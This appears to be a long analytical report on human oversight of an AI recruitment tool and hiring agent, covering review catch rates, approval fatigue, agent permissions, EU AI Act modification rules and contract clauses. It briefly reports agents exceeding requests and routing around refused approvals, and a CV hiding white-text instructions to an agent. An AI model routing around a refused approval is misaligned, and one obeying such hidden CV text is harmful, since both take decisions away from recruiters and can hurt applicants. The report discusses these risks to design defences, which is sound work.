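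Green wrote about governments, but the same could easily happen at the retailer. Its directors might reject a tool that wrongly turns away 20 suitable people a day, then approve it once the project team adds the sentence "a recruiter reviews every rejection", even though nobody has measured how many of the 20 the recruiter will find. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Kyra Wilson and her colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said that they reject nobody without human review, so many already rely on such reviews. They conclude that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. The EDPS also warns against using a human presence to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

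A common reply is that nobody should expect oversight to be enough by itself. Gaube and colleagues describe it as one safety layer within a larger risk management system, because it cannot address every risk. Data quality, testing, referral rules and monitoring of whole groups all remove errors that a recruiter would miss. On this view, an overseer who catches 40% of errors is useful as the last of five safeguards, though that rate would be poor if the overseer were the only one.

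This reply works better for the AI Act, which requires other safeguards besides oversight, than for Article 22 of the GDPR, which stops applying once a person is sufficiently involved. Article 22 is therefore much closer to what Green objects to. Safeguards can also fail together. If the consultancy's testers and the retailer's recruiters both learned what a good applicant looks like from the same past hires, neither group will notice when the system leaves out good applicants who don't resemble those hires.

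The other reply is to demand proof that oversight works before anyone relies on it. This concedes most of Green's argument and is part of his own proposal. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and give the public a say before adopting it. A private retailer will not give the public a say in its recruitment software, but it can test whether recruiters can oversee it. The objection that testing costs too much is weak when the alternative is paying recruiters for years to do a review that may add errors.

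Human involvement can also be justified on grounds that do not depend on catch rates. *Better together* (2025) treats it as a normative and political choice, which a society might make even if software could do all the checking. For example, an applicant may reasonably want a person to consider her explanation for a five-year gap. That is a good reason to give her someone to talk to, but it does not justify telling the directors that the tool's errors are under control.

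### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the share of recommendations that recruiters change, and suppliers like to put it on a dashboard. Suppose three recruiters each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

| Recruiter | Catch rate | False override rate | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and knows the job | 80% | 0.9% | about 49 | about 19 |
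| The recruiter from the opening example | 40% | 3% | about 49 | 58.5 |
| Changes recommendations at random | 4.9% | 4.9% | about 49 | about 94 |

The dashboard would show the same override rate for all three. A high rate is no better evidence, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode almost half of even the strongest advice and gained nothing. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, because the tool, the applicants or the recruiters have probably changed.

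To find the catch rate and the false override rate, the retailer has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can plant errors itself or have somebody else judge a sample of real cases.

### Planted errors

The tool's practice mode can measure both rates, as long as it uses old applications that the recruiters did not see in training. The recruiters should take the test under ordinary working conditions, as in the rehearsal before launch.

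The consultancy should report the results for each kind of error separately. A team might catch 85% of misread CVs but only 20% of undervalued career breaks, so a combined figure would depend mostly on how many of each the consultancy had planted.

Planting enough errors for a precise estimate is harder. If a recruiter catches eight of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%, which is far too wide to compare her with a colleague. With 100 planted errors, the interval for the same catch rate is roughly 30% to 50%. But at a realistic error rate of 5%, a test with 100 errors requires 2,000 applications, or about 167 hours of reading at five minutes each. The retailer can spread the test over several months and pool the whole team's results. It can also plant errors more densely, say 100 in 1,000 applications, but the measured catch rate will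 then probably be too high, because people who keep finding errors are likely to keep looking for them.

### Blind second review

Planted errors show only whether recruiters catch the faults that someone thought to plant. To check for other faults, a second recruiter judges real applications without seeing the score, the recommendation or the first recruiter's decision.

Suppose the tool proposes 8,000 rejections in a month. Recruiters confirm 7,750 and override 250, an override rate of 3.1%. The second recruiter gets all 250 overrides mixed with 500 randomly chosen confirmed rejections.

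1. Among the 500 confirmed rejections, she finds 20 suitable applicants, or 4%. Applied to all 7,750, this suggests that the recruiters missed about 310.
2. Among the 250 overrides, she finds that 90 applicants were suitable and 160 were not.
3. The tool therefore made about 400 wrong rejections, and the recruiters caught 90 of them. Their catch rate is 22.5%.
4. They also changed 160 of about 7,600 correct rejections, so their false override rate is 2.1%.

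If both kinds of error count equally, the review raises the total from 400 to 470. Given the sample size, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%, but even at 32% the review as it now runs would add more errors than it removes. If the retailer gives a missed applicant three times the weight of a wasted interview, the review lowers the weighted total from 1,200 to 1,090. The reduction would be larger if the recruiters concentrated on the cases where the tool is weakest.

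The second recruiter makes mistakes too. If she wrongly judges 2% of unsuitable applicants to be suitable, she will report about ten missed applicants among the 500 even if there were none. A third recruiter should therefore settle every disagreement, again without knowing who decided what. Having another language model do the second review would cost almost nothing, but that model could easily repeat the first one's mistake on career breaks and appear to confirm it. *BiasLab* (2026) found that language models lean consistently to one side on contested workplace questions, including employment gaps.

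This month's check takes about 63 hours, not counting the third recruiter's time. A smaller retailer could check fewer files once a quarter, but its estimates would be less precise.

### Differences between reviewers, groups and hours of the day

The retailer can use the tool's logs to decide where to look more closely. If it assigns applications to recruiters at random, the recruiters should have similar override rates. If one recruiter changes 1% of the tool's recommendations and another changes 9%, they are applying different standards, and an applicant's chances depend on which recruiter reviews the application. The retailer cannot tell from the logs which recruiter is right, so it should send more of both recruiters' cases to blind review.

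Override rates should also differ between groups of applicants when the tool's error rates do. If the consultancy's tests show that the tool wrongly rejects suitable applicants with career breaks twice as often as those without, recruiters ought to override more of those rejections. The same override rate for both groups suggests that recruiters are missing the weakness. It also matters whom the overrides favour, since participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured applicants like themselves. A recruiter who overrides rejections of men much more often than those of equally qualified women is adding bias, even if the tool has none.

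Reading times can reveal impossibly short reviews, but an average hides them. If recruiters spend eight seconds on each of 50 applications and ten minutes on each of another 50, the average is about five minutes, which is what the plan assumed. The retailer should look at the shortest times and whether they cluster before lunch or in the last hour of the day. If it also plots planted-error test results against reading time, it can find out how many minutes its recruiters need before they start catching errors.

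If the tool stores a recruiter's provisional choice before showing her the recommendation, the retailer can measure the tool's influence directly. The retailer can count how often she changed her mind to agree with the tool and, for cases in the blind review, how often that was a mistake. It can also use these records to compare the recruiters' provisional choices, the tool's recommendations and the final decisions. If the final decisions are worse than the recommendations, the retailer should change the review process before hiring more reviewers.

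### Who measures, and what happens to the results

As with the training material, the consultancy can supply the planted errors, but the retailer's experienced recruiters should decide the right answers. Someone outside both the consultancy's sales team and the retailer's recruitment department should draw the samples. The two companies can write the resulting figures into their contract as acceptance criteria.

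Recruiters should see their own results. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and participants in the experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A list of the applicants a recruiter missed last month, with the relevant line of each CV marked, would be more useful to her than a percentage. The retailer should not turn any of these figures into an individual target. If managers expect every recruiter to override 5% of recommendations, every recruiter will soon do so, and some will choose which ones to override at random.

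## Overseeing agents and systems that change after delivery

The ranking tool makes one recommendation per application, so a recruiter can consider it before it takes effect. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through many linked actions, choosing each one based on the results so far. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes agents as systems that take in information from their environment and carry out actions that may affect it, such as sending commands to other software.

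Suppose the consultancy turns the tool into an agent that handles an application from start to finish. It reads the CV, scores it, searches the store's calendar, sends an invitation or a rejection, deals with the reply and updates the database. Since scoring applicants is one of its linked steps, the whole agent is high-risk. A recruiter who reviews only finished files will discover a wrong rejection only after the applicant has received it.

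### 8,000 actions a day

If the agent completes 200 tasks a day and each takes about 40 actions, it performs about 8,000 actions a day. Most are harmless, such as opening a calendar. Suppose 3%, or 240, are consequential: 80 rejections, 120 invitations and 40 others, such as cancelling an interview.

| What a recruiter approves | Approvals a day | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, at 20 seconds each | 8,000 | about 44 hours |
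| Only the consequential actions, at 20 seconds each | 240 | 80 minutes |
| The same 240, with five minutes for each rejection | 240 | about 7 hours 33 minutes |

Approving every action would keep six recruiters busy all day. Approving only the consequential ones would take 80 minutes at 20 seconds each, but 20 seconds is only enough to check that an invitation names the right store and time. If recruiters read each rejected application properly, the same approvals would take one of them a full day. A supplier that quotes the 80 minutes should explain which decisions it expects people to make in 20 seconds.

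Software developers already work with agents that ask for permission, and when the requests are too frequent, some approve them without review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they are short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them what the command would do to their files. Since all 290 reports concern failures, they can't show how often a review prevented one.

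According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft wants agents to send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. All three companies sell agents and benefit commercially from fewer interruptions, but the figures for the retailer support their position.

### Who decides what is consequential

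*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Written rules block some actions and allow others, and everything else goes to a person. This default is sensible because it requires approval for actions that nobody anticipated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier, in which the agent notifies the user and goes ahead unless she cancels within, say, 30 seconds. A recruiter on the telephone will miss that window, so this tier suits draft emails better than rejections.

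The retailer should decide which of the agent's actions need approval, because it knows how they affect applicants. Even moving an interview by a day can mean that a parent without childcare misses out on the job. The consultancy knows what each command does to the software, so it should turn the retailer's list into rules that the agent cannot change.

A language model can also sort the actions. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research prototype, a model assesses whether a proposed action is irreversible or potentially harmful, and is instructed to require approval when unsure. This can catch actions that are missing from the list, but the model may misjudge an action's importance for the same reason that the agent chose it. It is safer to let the model add approvals but never remove any that the retailer requires.

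*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests that a system could learn from its users and stop asking about actions they always approve. This would be dangerous for a hiring agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit rather than growing trust, so the agent could gain a permanent permission because a recruiter was temporarily tired.

Suppose the sorting is 95% accurate. Each day it misses 12 of the 240 consequential actions, so 3,000 go ahead without review over 250 working days. It also wrongly refers 388 of the 7,760 harmless actions each day. The recruiter then gets 616 requests a day, nearly two thirds of them unnecessary, and will probably review the necessary ones less carefully. The retailer could check a random 100 of the unreviewed actions each day, but it would find a missed one only about every six days. A weekly list of the kinds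 of action the agent took for the first time would be shorter and more likely to reveal a gap in the rules.

Even perfect sorting of single actions misses harm that comes from combining them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be permissible by itself and still complete something the user forbade. For example, the retailer may let the agent read applicants' requests for disability adjustments and email store managers. If the agent includes a request in an email, it discloses health information, though neither permission was a mistake. An approval request should therefore show the exact action and what it would complete, such as "This email tells the store manager about the applicant's disability."

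Recruiters can also approve a whole plan or a batch of actions, two options listed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A plan shows how the steps fit together and takes less time to approve. But the agent may have to depart from it as soon as an applicant replies, and a significant departure should require new approval.

### Limits that work when nobody is watching

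Permissions are the simplest limit. A recruiting agent, for example, needs access to interview calendars but not to payroll. But participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents did more than asked while staying within their permissions, and that they looked for another route when someone refused a request. If a recruiter refuses to approve a rejection email, the software should also stop the agent from sending the rejection by text message or quietly closing the file.

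Limits on money, time and volume do not depend on anyone judging an action correctly. The retailer could bar the agent from spending money, stop a task after 60 actions, and let the agent send at most 20 rejections an hour, and only while an overseer is on duty. A fault that went unnoticed for three hours would then affect at most 60 applicants.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is not enough if the remaining risk to people's rights would be unacceptable. It recommends approval before high-impact actions, an undo function where possible, and limits the deployer can adjust. Only steps that depend on an action awaiting approval need to wait, so the agent can arrange other interviews while a recruiter considers one rejection. The consultancy can also make some actions reversible, for instance by holding emails in an outbox for an hour before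 sending them.

The same work describes a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. An agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action affecting people. The retailer's agent does all three. It reads CVs from strangers, one of whom could hide an instruction to the agent in white text, and it can then email the other applicants. The consultancy could use one component that reads CVs but cannot send anything, and another that sends emails but receives only a name, a time and an approved template.

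### Can an agent satisfy Article 14?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) of the AI Act presupposes control that is hard to establish over agents. It assumes that people can follow what a system does in real time and can halt or reverse it, but agents may act too quickly and in too many places. Somebody must specify in advance what will trigger an automatic shutdown, which is hard when an agent meets new situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there is none once an applicant has read a rejection and taken another job. Close supervision also removes much of the saving the client bought the agent for.

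They add that deployers need not implement the oversight measures that providers specify. That claim seems too strong, since Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to follow the instructions for use. Their criticism applies better to vague instructions, which give deployers little to follow.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that reacting to an agent's actions is not enough. Their answer is to exercise part of the oversight before the agent acts. The person responsible writes what they call a normative agenda, then examines what the agent did and revises the agenda. It has four kinds of content, which the retailer could fill in like this:

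| Content | For the retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Fill interview slots with suitable applicants, and put suitability before speed |
| Boundaries | Invite applicants and move interviews, but never send a rejection without approval |
| Considerations for cases that no rule settles | Applicants with caring duties or a disability should have a fair chance to attend |
| Triggers for handing over to a person | A complaint, a reply that the agent cannot interpret, or ten closed files in an hour |

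The considerations matter because a series of decisions can be wrong even when each one looks reasonable. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision. The retailer's agent might close the file of anyone who can't attend the first available interview, and so exclude many parents. A recruiter approving one closure would not notice the pattern, but someone comparing a month of closures with the agenda could.

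Baum and colleagues map their proposal onto Article 14(4). Records that people can compare with the agenda help them understand and monitor the agent, and an agenda written as reasons helps them interpret the agent's actions. The triggers and the power to revise the agenda help them override and stop the agent. The mapping makes a good case that the Act allows oversight in advance. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a well-written agenda has no effect if the agent ignores it.

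They accept this and warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They also think that present systems probably don't meet their conditions and that, if so, the client should postpone high-risk uses. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether the law can work for agents than about the agents in use today.

How well people can oversee an agent probably depends on how open its job is. A hiring agent has few ways to harm an applicant, and ordinary software outside the model can block a rejection until someone approves it. Nobody could list the ways an office assistant might cause harm if it had access to every system and instructions to "help with recruitment". To test the hiring agent, the consultancy can give it 50 cases that should trigger a handover and count how many reach a recruiter before anything irreversible happens.

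The retailer also needs records that show whether a person could have stepped in. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a plain log of permitted actions cannot establish this. It may show that the agent sent a rejection at 14:03, but not whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. The log should also include who was on duty, what they could stop and how long the agent held the action before carrying it out. Janssen's argument rests on reasoning alone, as the paper reports no results from a planned experiment with expert panels.

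### When the tests no longer describe the system

A test evaluates one version of a system, used for a particular purpose on particular data. Any of these can change after delivery, for both the ranking tool and the agent. A vendor may update the language model, a popular job site may adopt a new CV template, or the retailer may start using shop-work scores for warehouse jobs. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, advises teams to review an agent's legal classification whenever its purpose, data access, tools or affected users change. The client should reopen the impact assessment at the same time.

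New users alone can invalidate a test. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that the AI company Anthropic built to run a vending machine in its offices. An improved version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Those losses were trivial, but a consultancy that tests an agent only on its own staff could likewise miss failures that appear when a client's applicants use it.

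### Substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change after release qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it does one of two things:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, including human oversight
- it changes the intended purpose that the provider assessed

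A client that substantially modifies a system may become its provider. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) includes changes to human oversight among these modifications. For instance, if the retailer replaces mandatory approval with a 30-second veto, that could be a substantial modification even though the model stays the same.

Where a system continues to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented. The consultancy might specify that it will retrain the model every quarter on new applications, and release the new version only if wrong rejections of people with career breaks do not increase. A statement that "the model may improve over time" would not limit what could change.

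Agents make the definition of a substantial modification harder to apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats choosing among documented tools as normal operation if the provider tested and assessed it. Learning from live data may be a substantial modification if the provider did not assess it beforehand. Gradual drift is the hardest case. Suppose a hiring agent remembers that applicants from one town often cancel, and slowly offers them fewer interviews. Nobody changed the system on a particular day, so there is no obvious moment for a new assessment.

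*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes saving the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original tests. It also argues that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully enter the EU market. That is a plausible reading of the requirements, but authorities cannot enforce them against recruitment tools until December 2027.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds it uncertain how much change counts as substantial. The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as planned for 2026. Before relying on its own interpretation, a supplier should check whether the guidelines have been published.

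### Small updates and how to retest

An update that falls below the legal threshold can still undermine oversight. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for when people cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. The retailer's recruiters may have learned to distrust scores for two-column CVs. If an update fixes those scores but makes the tool undervalue foreign diplomas, the recruiters will keep checking two-column CVs instead of CVs with foreign diplomas.

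To detect new errors, the consultancy can test the tool on the same set of old applications before and after each update. Suppose the tool was wrong about 20 of 200 applications, and an update corrected 14 of these errors but introduced 12 new ones. The total falls to 18, but two thirds of those errors would be new to the recruiters. The consultancy should look for what those 12 applications have in common before it releases the update.

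Some differences may be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The consultancy should also run the old version twice. If those two runs disagree on five applications, a change in 26 results is clearly more than the usual variation.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes that affect how much they should rely on the system, because users would soon stop reading the notices if they were told about every change. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly suggests that US government agencies give notice when an update significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. A notice to a recruiter may need only two sentences: "The tool now reads two-column CVs correctly. Check every rejection with a foreign diploma yourself."

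To prevent unnoticed changes, the consultancy can require every update to pass the tests before it goes live. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes such a gate for credit agents. The underlying model stays fixed, and the gate records every change it accepts or rejects. The evidence comes from a simulation without a real model or any data on protected groups, so it supports the record-keeping more than the safety of the result. The paper also notes that US banking guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, which leaves suppliers to US banks without an official procedure to follow.

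### Who should notice a change

Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data about a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes this monitoring as a continuous check for substantial modifications. Since the deployer holds many of the records, the two could divide the work like this:

| Change | Who should notice | Whom to tell | Who retests, and what |
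|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the language model | The consultancy | The head of recruitment, before release | The consultancy runs the fixed set and the handover cases |
| CVs or applicants change | The retailer's analyst | The consultancy | Both, on a fresh sample of applications that recruiters have judged without scores |
| A manager wants to use the tool for another job | The retailer's owner of the tool | The consultancy and whoever maintains the impact assessment | Both, before the new use starts |
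| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Whoever grants it | The other company and the overseers | The consultancy tests combinations with the existing permissions |
| Recruiters lose time or authority | The retailer's compliance officer | The consultancy, if the instructions depend on them | The retailer repeats the planted-error test |

Whoever retests should have the power to delay the change, and the contract should require notice early enough to allow a test.

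Software can help with the second row by comparing new applications with those in the original data and raising an alert when they differ too much. Ferrario and Hatherley warn that a fixed threshold often works badly where conditions vary. Seasonal applicants might trigger an alert every November, so the retailer should compare November with previous Novembers. An alert shows only that the applications have changed, so somebody still has to check whether the tool makes more mistakes with them.

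Some discoveries, such as serious incidents, cannot wait for a retest. The Commission has issued draft guidance and a template for reporting such incidents, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

### When the supplier has left

A provider's duties under the AI Act continue after the project ends. If the consultancy supplied the tool under its own name, it must still monitor the tool's performance while clients use it. It will struggle if it has lost access to the retailer's data and nobody pays for the work. If the retailer is the provider, it must monitor the tool itself, though it may have no one who can run a test. If the consultancy only gave advice, the retailer has to deal with the tool's vendor directly.

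Before it leaves, the consultancy should therefore give the retailer:

- the fixed test set with its agreed answers, the last results and a way to run it without the consultancy's help
- a list of every component and version, with the date when each vendor will stop supporting it
- control of the vendor accounts, so that notices of updates do not go to a consultant who has moved to another project
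- an expiry date for the test results, after which somebody must repeat the tests

The retailer also needs a named person to receive all this. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, a trade-press article, recommends that every important AI workflow have a human owner with the authority to change or suspend it. The owner does not have to be a programmer, but needs a budget to hire one. The consultancy can check the arrangement by having the owner run the tests, read the results and withdraw the agent's permission to send emails, with no consultant present.

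If nobody can retest the system, the retailer can keep the old version only while the vendor supports it and the applicants and jobs stay much the same. Once either condition fails, the retailer should switch off the scores and go back to listing applicants in order of arrival. It could still keep the agent for a narrower job, such as drafting interview invitations that a recruiter checks and sends.

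## Contracts, proof and liability

Many AI policies and contracts contain some version of the sentence "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review", according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. If the consultancy and the retailer put it in their contract for the ranking tool, the retailer could satisfy it by having one tired recruiter glance at 500 recommendations a day, and neither company could prove a breach.

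### Rewriting the clause

The commentary suggests examining a control through eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Suppose the retailer employs three recruiters and wants every proposed rejection reviewed. The clause could then read as follows:

1. The tool holds each proposed rejection until a recruiter has recorded a decision. It never sends one because a deadline has passed.
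2. Only recruiters named in an annex may decide. Each has completed the agreed training, and the retailer schedules at least three of them every working day.
3. The recruiter sees the original CV and the job requirements, records a provisional choice, and then sees the score, the recommendation and any warnings.
4. The retailer schedules five minutes for each proposed rejection with a score from 40 to 59 and two minutes for each of the others. Applications that do not fit into the day wait until the next.
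5. The recruiter may shortlist an applicant without asking anyone. The head of recruitment may stop all rejections at once.
6. The tool records both choices, the reason, the reading time, the versions in use and what appeared on the screen.
7. Before launch, the recruiters review 1,000 proposed rejections from old applications, 100 of them wrong. They must correct at least 70 of the 100 and wrongly change no more than 18 of the other 900.
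8. If a later test or blind review falls short, the head of recruitment stops the affected rejections, and whichever company caused the failure has ten working days to put it right.

The pass mark in the seventh item should leave a margin. If the tool proposes 1,000 rejections in real use and 5% are wrong, recruiters who perform exactly at the pass mark miss 15 of the 50 errors and add 19 of their own, for a total of 34. They will probably catch a smaller share than in the test, where errors were more frequent. If they catch only half, 44 errors remain, still fewer than the tool's 50. The test takes about 48 hours of reading, so the contract should also state who pays for it.

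A consultancy may reasonably object to guaranteeing the performance of people it doesn't employ, so it should promise the result only under the staffing conditions in the clause. If the recruiters had the agreed time and still failed the test, the screens, the warnings or the training material probably need work, which is the consultancy's job. If they had half the agreed time, the two companies can repeat the test with the full time. A pass would suggest that the retailer's staffing caused the failure.

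### A promise, a mechanism and a record

Mondaq distinguishes the stated control (what the contract promises) from the operating control that carries it out and the evidence that it operated. The retailer can have any of these without the others. Its contract might require approval while a software setting releases every rejection at six o'clock. Its recruiters might read carefully but leave no record. Or its log might contain 400 approvals entered in one batch.

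In a dispute, the two companies will need different records:

| Question | What the consultancy keeps | What the retailer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool perform as promised? | Test results by group, known faults, version history | Results of blind reviews, complaints |
| Could a recruiter have stopped this rejection? | Test results for the hold and stop functions in that version | The day's rota, the length of the queue, who had authority |
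| Did she consider the application? | What the tool displayed to her | Her two choices, her reason, the reading time |
| Did anyone act on a known fault? | Reports received, repairs and their dates | Reports sent, suspensions, applicants reconsidered |
| Who accepted the remaining risk? | Its advice and conditions of use | The impact assessment and the name of whoever approved it |

Each company should have a copy of the other's essential records from the start, because after a serious error each will hold the evidence most damaging to itself.

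Janssen points out that tamper protection can show that nobody altered a record afterwards, but not that the record contains the fact in dispute. For example, an agency reviewer's assignment may end on Friday while her password still works on Monday. A tamper-protected log will contain her approvals, but only a dated list of assignments can show that she no longer had authority to give them. Janssen also accepts that even a record with all the necessary details may be false or selective. The rota and payroll therefore help, since they exist for other purposes and can contradict the log.

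### Two public templates

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are the most useful free starting point. A public buyer attaches them to its main contract and fills in the annexes. Their disclaimer states that they are a working document, not an official Commission position. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also has a commentary and a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. Private companies can use the clauses too. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes them as an increasingly common reference for private contracts.

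Their oversight article repeats the five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act almost word for word. The specific measures belong in Annex F, which contains only an instruction to describe them, and the clause that makes the annex binding is optional. A buyer who copies the template without completing Annex F gets a clause that is more detailed than "subject to human review" but still names no specific measures. The eight items above would fit in the annex. The description of the system can also include an algorithm that is not legally AI, so the retailer could use the same clauses for a written scoring rule.

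The US template is the Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which sets out what federal agencies should secure when they buy AI. It replaced a 2024 memorandum and puts more weight on competition among suppliers. According to the Digital Government Hub's summary, *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, it covers the whole purchase, from identifying risks to closing the contract, including performance monitoring and protection against dependence on one vendor.

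| Subject | EU model clauses | M-25-22 | What the retailer should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The abilities in Article 14, with a blank annex | Contracts must support the separate federal rules on high-impact AI | People, minutes, powers and a pass mark |
| Logs | The supplier keeps those it controls and hands them over at the end; live access is optional | Agencies must be able to monitor performance | Live access, in a format that the retailer can search |
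| Model changes | New documents and a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Notice before the vendor adds new AI features | Notice and test results before every change of model |
| Audit | Once a year, and after a substantial modification | Regular evaluation by the agency | An extra audit after a failed test |
| Suspension | No express right for the buyer | Left to each contract and the federal rules | An immediate right, without a financial penalty |
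| Exit | Logs and data sets, and optionally the information needed to manage risks alone | Portable data and transfer of knowledge | The test set, and a trial of the handover |

The EU clauses also leave the supplier to judge whether the system's remaining risk is acceptable. A consultancy can judge the technical risk, but the retailer should not let it decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable, since the consultancy gains if the system launches. The contract can make the consultancy's judgement subject to the retailer's impact assessment.

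### Notice, audit, suspension and exit

Giving notice is difficult because the consultancy may not control the change. Members of a discussion group convened by the UK's financial authorities describe limited control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). If the model vendor gives the consultancy ten days' notice, the consultancy can't honestly promise the retailer 30. It can instead choose a model version that the vendor agrees to keep available for a fixed period, or promise to switch off the scores if an untested version replaces the current one. The contract can let urgent security repairs go ahead at once, as long as the consultancy runs the usual tests within, say, two working days.

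The EU model clauses are strongest on audits. The buyer can send an independent auditor, who may interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. The buyer then sets a reasonable deadline for the supplier to fix any problems and may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor. It also normally reimburses the supplier's costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. A retailer that buys a small tool and cannot afford a full audit every year could instead choose ten rejections each quarter and require the consultancy to explain them from the records within a week.

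The right to suspend can be worthless if it is expensive to use. If the retailer pays €1 for each application, with a minimum of €10,000 a month, it would still owe the minimum for a month in which it had switched the tool off because of a fault. The contract should stop the charge when a suspension follows a failed test or an unexplained gap between groups, and it should protect a suspension made in good faith even if the alarm turns out to be false. The consultancy needs a similar right. If the logs show that the retailer has gone back to rejecting applicants without reading their CVs, the consultancy should be able to disable the "reject" label while leaving recruiters access to every CV.

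When the contract ends, the EU clauses require the supplier to hand over its logs, and on request the data sets as well, in a common file format. The retailer should test this during the contract by opening a sample of logs without the consultancy's software. The AI Act requires the retailer to keep logs under its control for at least six months, but an applicant may be able to sue after that. The GDPR does not allow indefinite storage, so the contract should base the retention period on the time limits for claims in each country where the retailer hires.

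### When the client has only the supplier's word

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), shows that firms often rely on contracts instead of technical knowledge when they use AI from third parties. In the survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had developed themselves. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 24% did so for third-party AI. Third parties supplied 39% of all the AI systems in the survey, but 53% of those that firms considered most important.

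For those important third-party systems, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The survey had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 who answered the full questionnaire. The results describe these firms, not the whole financial sector. They are also self-reported, and nobody tested whether the 77% understood their own systems.

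Even so, the gap is large. Banks have specialists who check models and regulators who ask to see their work, so a retailer is unlikely to understand a bought-in tool better than a bank does. The survey also found that approval before launch was more common than monitoring afterwards, and Lewis Silkin adds that only a minority of firms had tested plans for leaving their cloud suppliers. Contracts that cover only the launch would make this weakness worse.

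Negotiation alone may not close the gap. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), participants said that talks with AI suppliers were slow because some suppliers did not know which rules regulated firms had to follow. Several participants wanted minimum standards for those suppliers. Such standards would help a small retailer even more, since it depends on a large vendor's standard terms and can seldom negotiate them.

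### What a contract can shift

A contract can settle who does the work, who pays for it and who bears any loss. It generally can't relieve a company of a statutory duty or take away an applicant's rights, because neither the authority nor the applicant agreed to the contract. For example, the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires gets a provider the help it needs from its supplier without making the supplier the provider.

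UK regulators take the same position under existing law. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA has told firms they can't outsource responsibility to technology vendors. According to Legal 500, the Competition and Markets Authority says a business remains responsible for what its customer-facing AI agent does, even if it bought the agent from someone else.

Companies therefore use indemnities, which are promises to reimburse another party for a loss. In the EU model clauses, the supplier indemnifies the buyer against third-party claims about intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". It is unclear whether "equivalent rights" covers a discrimination claim from an applicant whom the tool marked down for a career break. The retailer should have discrimination named in the indemnity, and the consultancy should exclude cases in which recruiters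 ignored its instructions.

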